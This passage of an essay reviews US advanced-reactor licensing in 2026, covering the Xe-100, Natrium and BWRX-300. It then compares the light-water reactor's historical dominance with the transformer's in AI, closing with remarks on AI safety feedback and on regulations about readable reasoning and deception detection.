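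The old rules made other designs harder to license, but not impossible. Dow, a chemicals company, applied to build a gas-cooled plant in March 2025, a year before regulators approved Part 53. The review kept to an 18-month schedule, and Dow received a permit.

### Advanced reactors in 2026

Dow's construction permit was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in the United States in nearly 60 years. It was issued on 9 November, according to *Landmark NRC Construction Permit Ushers in Next Phase for Dow's Xe-100 HTGR* (Patel, 2026). It was also the third permit for an advanced reactor this year, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Issues First Construction Permit in Nearly 60 Years* (2026). Some of these new projects still use light water.

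| Project | Coolant | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Natrium, Wyoming (345 megawatts) | Liquid sodium | Construction began in April; TerraPower, the developer, plans to start operating it in 2031 |
| Long Mott, Texas (four 80-megawatt Xe-100 reactors) | Gas | Dow has a permit but has not decided to build |
| Clinch River, Tennessee (one BWRX-300) | Ordinary water | The Tennessee Valley Authority received a construction permit in September |

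World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026) reports that Dow may make a preliminary investment decision in 2027 and start the reactors in the early 2030s. Dow still needs a separate licence to operate them. X-energy, which designed the plant's Xe-100 reactors, expects the plant to need an emergency planning zone with a radius of 400 metres, compared with 16 kilometres for a conventional light-water plant. The smaller zone covers 1/1,600 of the area, partly because each Xe-100 produces 200 megawatts of heat, while a large light-water reactor produces about 3,000.

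There is also direct evidence that this kind of reactor can survive a loss of cooling. In 2023, Chinese engineers switched off the cooling of two similar gas-cooled reactors running at most of their full power, and both cooled down on their own.

TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium project in Wyoming has reached construction, but in September it lost its main contractor, Bechtel, a partner since 2020. *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (World Nuclear News, 2026) reports that TerraPower will look for a new contractor and doesn't expect a delay. *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates' Natrium nuclear power plant project* (Bleizeffer, 2026) also reports that the 2031 date stands. Bechtel called Natrium's permit the first ever for a commercial reactor in the United States that does not use light water, overlooking Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado from the 1960s that closed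 in 1989 after years of poor reliability.

The US construction permit for a BWRX-300, a small light-water reactor, in Tennessee (World Nuclear News, *First construction permit issued for BWRX-300 SMR in the US*, 2026) suggests that light water may keep its advantage even as reactors get smaller. Light-water reactors already have suppliers, fuel and trained operators. Energy Intelligence argues that large reactors cost so much that the US Department of Energy had to turn to small ones, and the department started with a small light-water design.

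Regulators have now removed much of the legal obstacle to rival reactor designs, which will have to compete on cost. Canary Media's *With federal funding windfall, X-energy advances small nuclear reactor* reports that X-energy hopes to build up to 144 reactors, enough to learn a lot from repetition. But *Is nuclear finally moving faster?* (Young, 2026) finds that costs are still high and some projects are in trouble. Seventy years after Shippingport's designers chose light water, nobody knows whether a gas-cooled or sodium-cooled reactor can produce cheaper electricity in the United States.

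### How well the comparison fits AI

AI most resembles nuclear power in its origins. In both fields, engineers adopted equipment that others had paid to develop for another purpose.

| | Light-water reactors | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier use that helped | Submarines | Video games, which paid for the first GPUs |
| Life of the equipment | About 60 years for a new plant | About six years for servers |
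| Time to test a new design | Often a decade or more | Weeks or months for a training run |
| Cost of another copy | Billions of dollars and years of construction | Very little for the weights, though each copy needs chips to run |
| Who decided | The Navy, a government commission and two manufacturers, then dozens of electricity companies | A few large laboratories, chipmakers and many smaller developers |
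| Rivals at the time | Several working reactors, with disputed safety advantages | Working hybrids, but no readable or provable model near the frontier |

Submarines shaped nuclear power more specifically than video games shaped deep learning. Rickover chose the light-water reactor for submarines because it was compact, and that compactness made it harder to keep safe on land. Video games led to the GPU, which is bad for some designs but suits the transformer and most of its rivals.

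AI developers can also switch designs much more often than reactor operators can. Over the 60-year life of one reactor, a company would replace its servers about ten times. It can even try a new architecture on its existing chips or convert a trained model to one, whereas nobody can turn a light-water reactor into a gas-cooled one. If AI stays with the transformer for decades, the lifespan of its equipment will not be a good explanation.

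Fast feedback helps less with safety than with performance. A laboratory knows within weeks whether a new model writes better code, while reactor buyers in the 1960s waited years to learn how well their plants performed. But a rare failure may appear only after millions of people have used a model, or after someone gives it control of something important. The accident at Three Mile Island came four years after the last order for an American plant of its generation. AI companies could discover a dangerous weakness in a design just as late, even after testing its abilities thoroughly.

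Because models are easy to copy, a company could replace an old model everywhere within days if a safer one existed. But a flawed model can also spread to millions of users before anyone notices the flaw, while a flawed reactor design spreads only as fast as people can build reactors.

A few AI laboratories should be able to agree on a change more easily than dozens of electricity companies could have. Each laboratory also trains one model after another, so it can learn from its mistakes, unlike a company that bought a single reactor. But concentrating decisions in a few laboratories is also risky. Rickover's preference shaped an industry because so few people were in a position to choose, and the designers of a leading model could have the same influence if others copy it.

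The comparison is weakest for safer alternatives to ordinary transformers. Engineers in the 1950s had several reactor designs whose estimated costs differed by less than a factor of two. When options are that close, a submarine programme can easily decide the outcome. Weight-sparse transformers need at least 100 times as much computation as ordinary ones, which explains why companies prefer ordinary ones without any accident of history. The comparison fits the choice between attention and recurrence better, because the two need similar amounts of computation, but recurrence has no clear safety advantage.

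Nuclear regulation may be more useful to AI policymakers than Rickover's choice. A rule that every leading model must write out its reasoning would protect a useful way of supervising today's models. But it could also exclude a model that doesn't reason in words, even if people could read its internal computation directly, just as containment rules made developers of gas-cooled reactors pay for a building the reactors might not need. A rule that required developers to show they can detect deception, by whatever method, would avoid this problem. As with Part 53, developers would have to produce the evidence, and regulators would need enough expertise to judge it.
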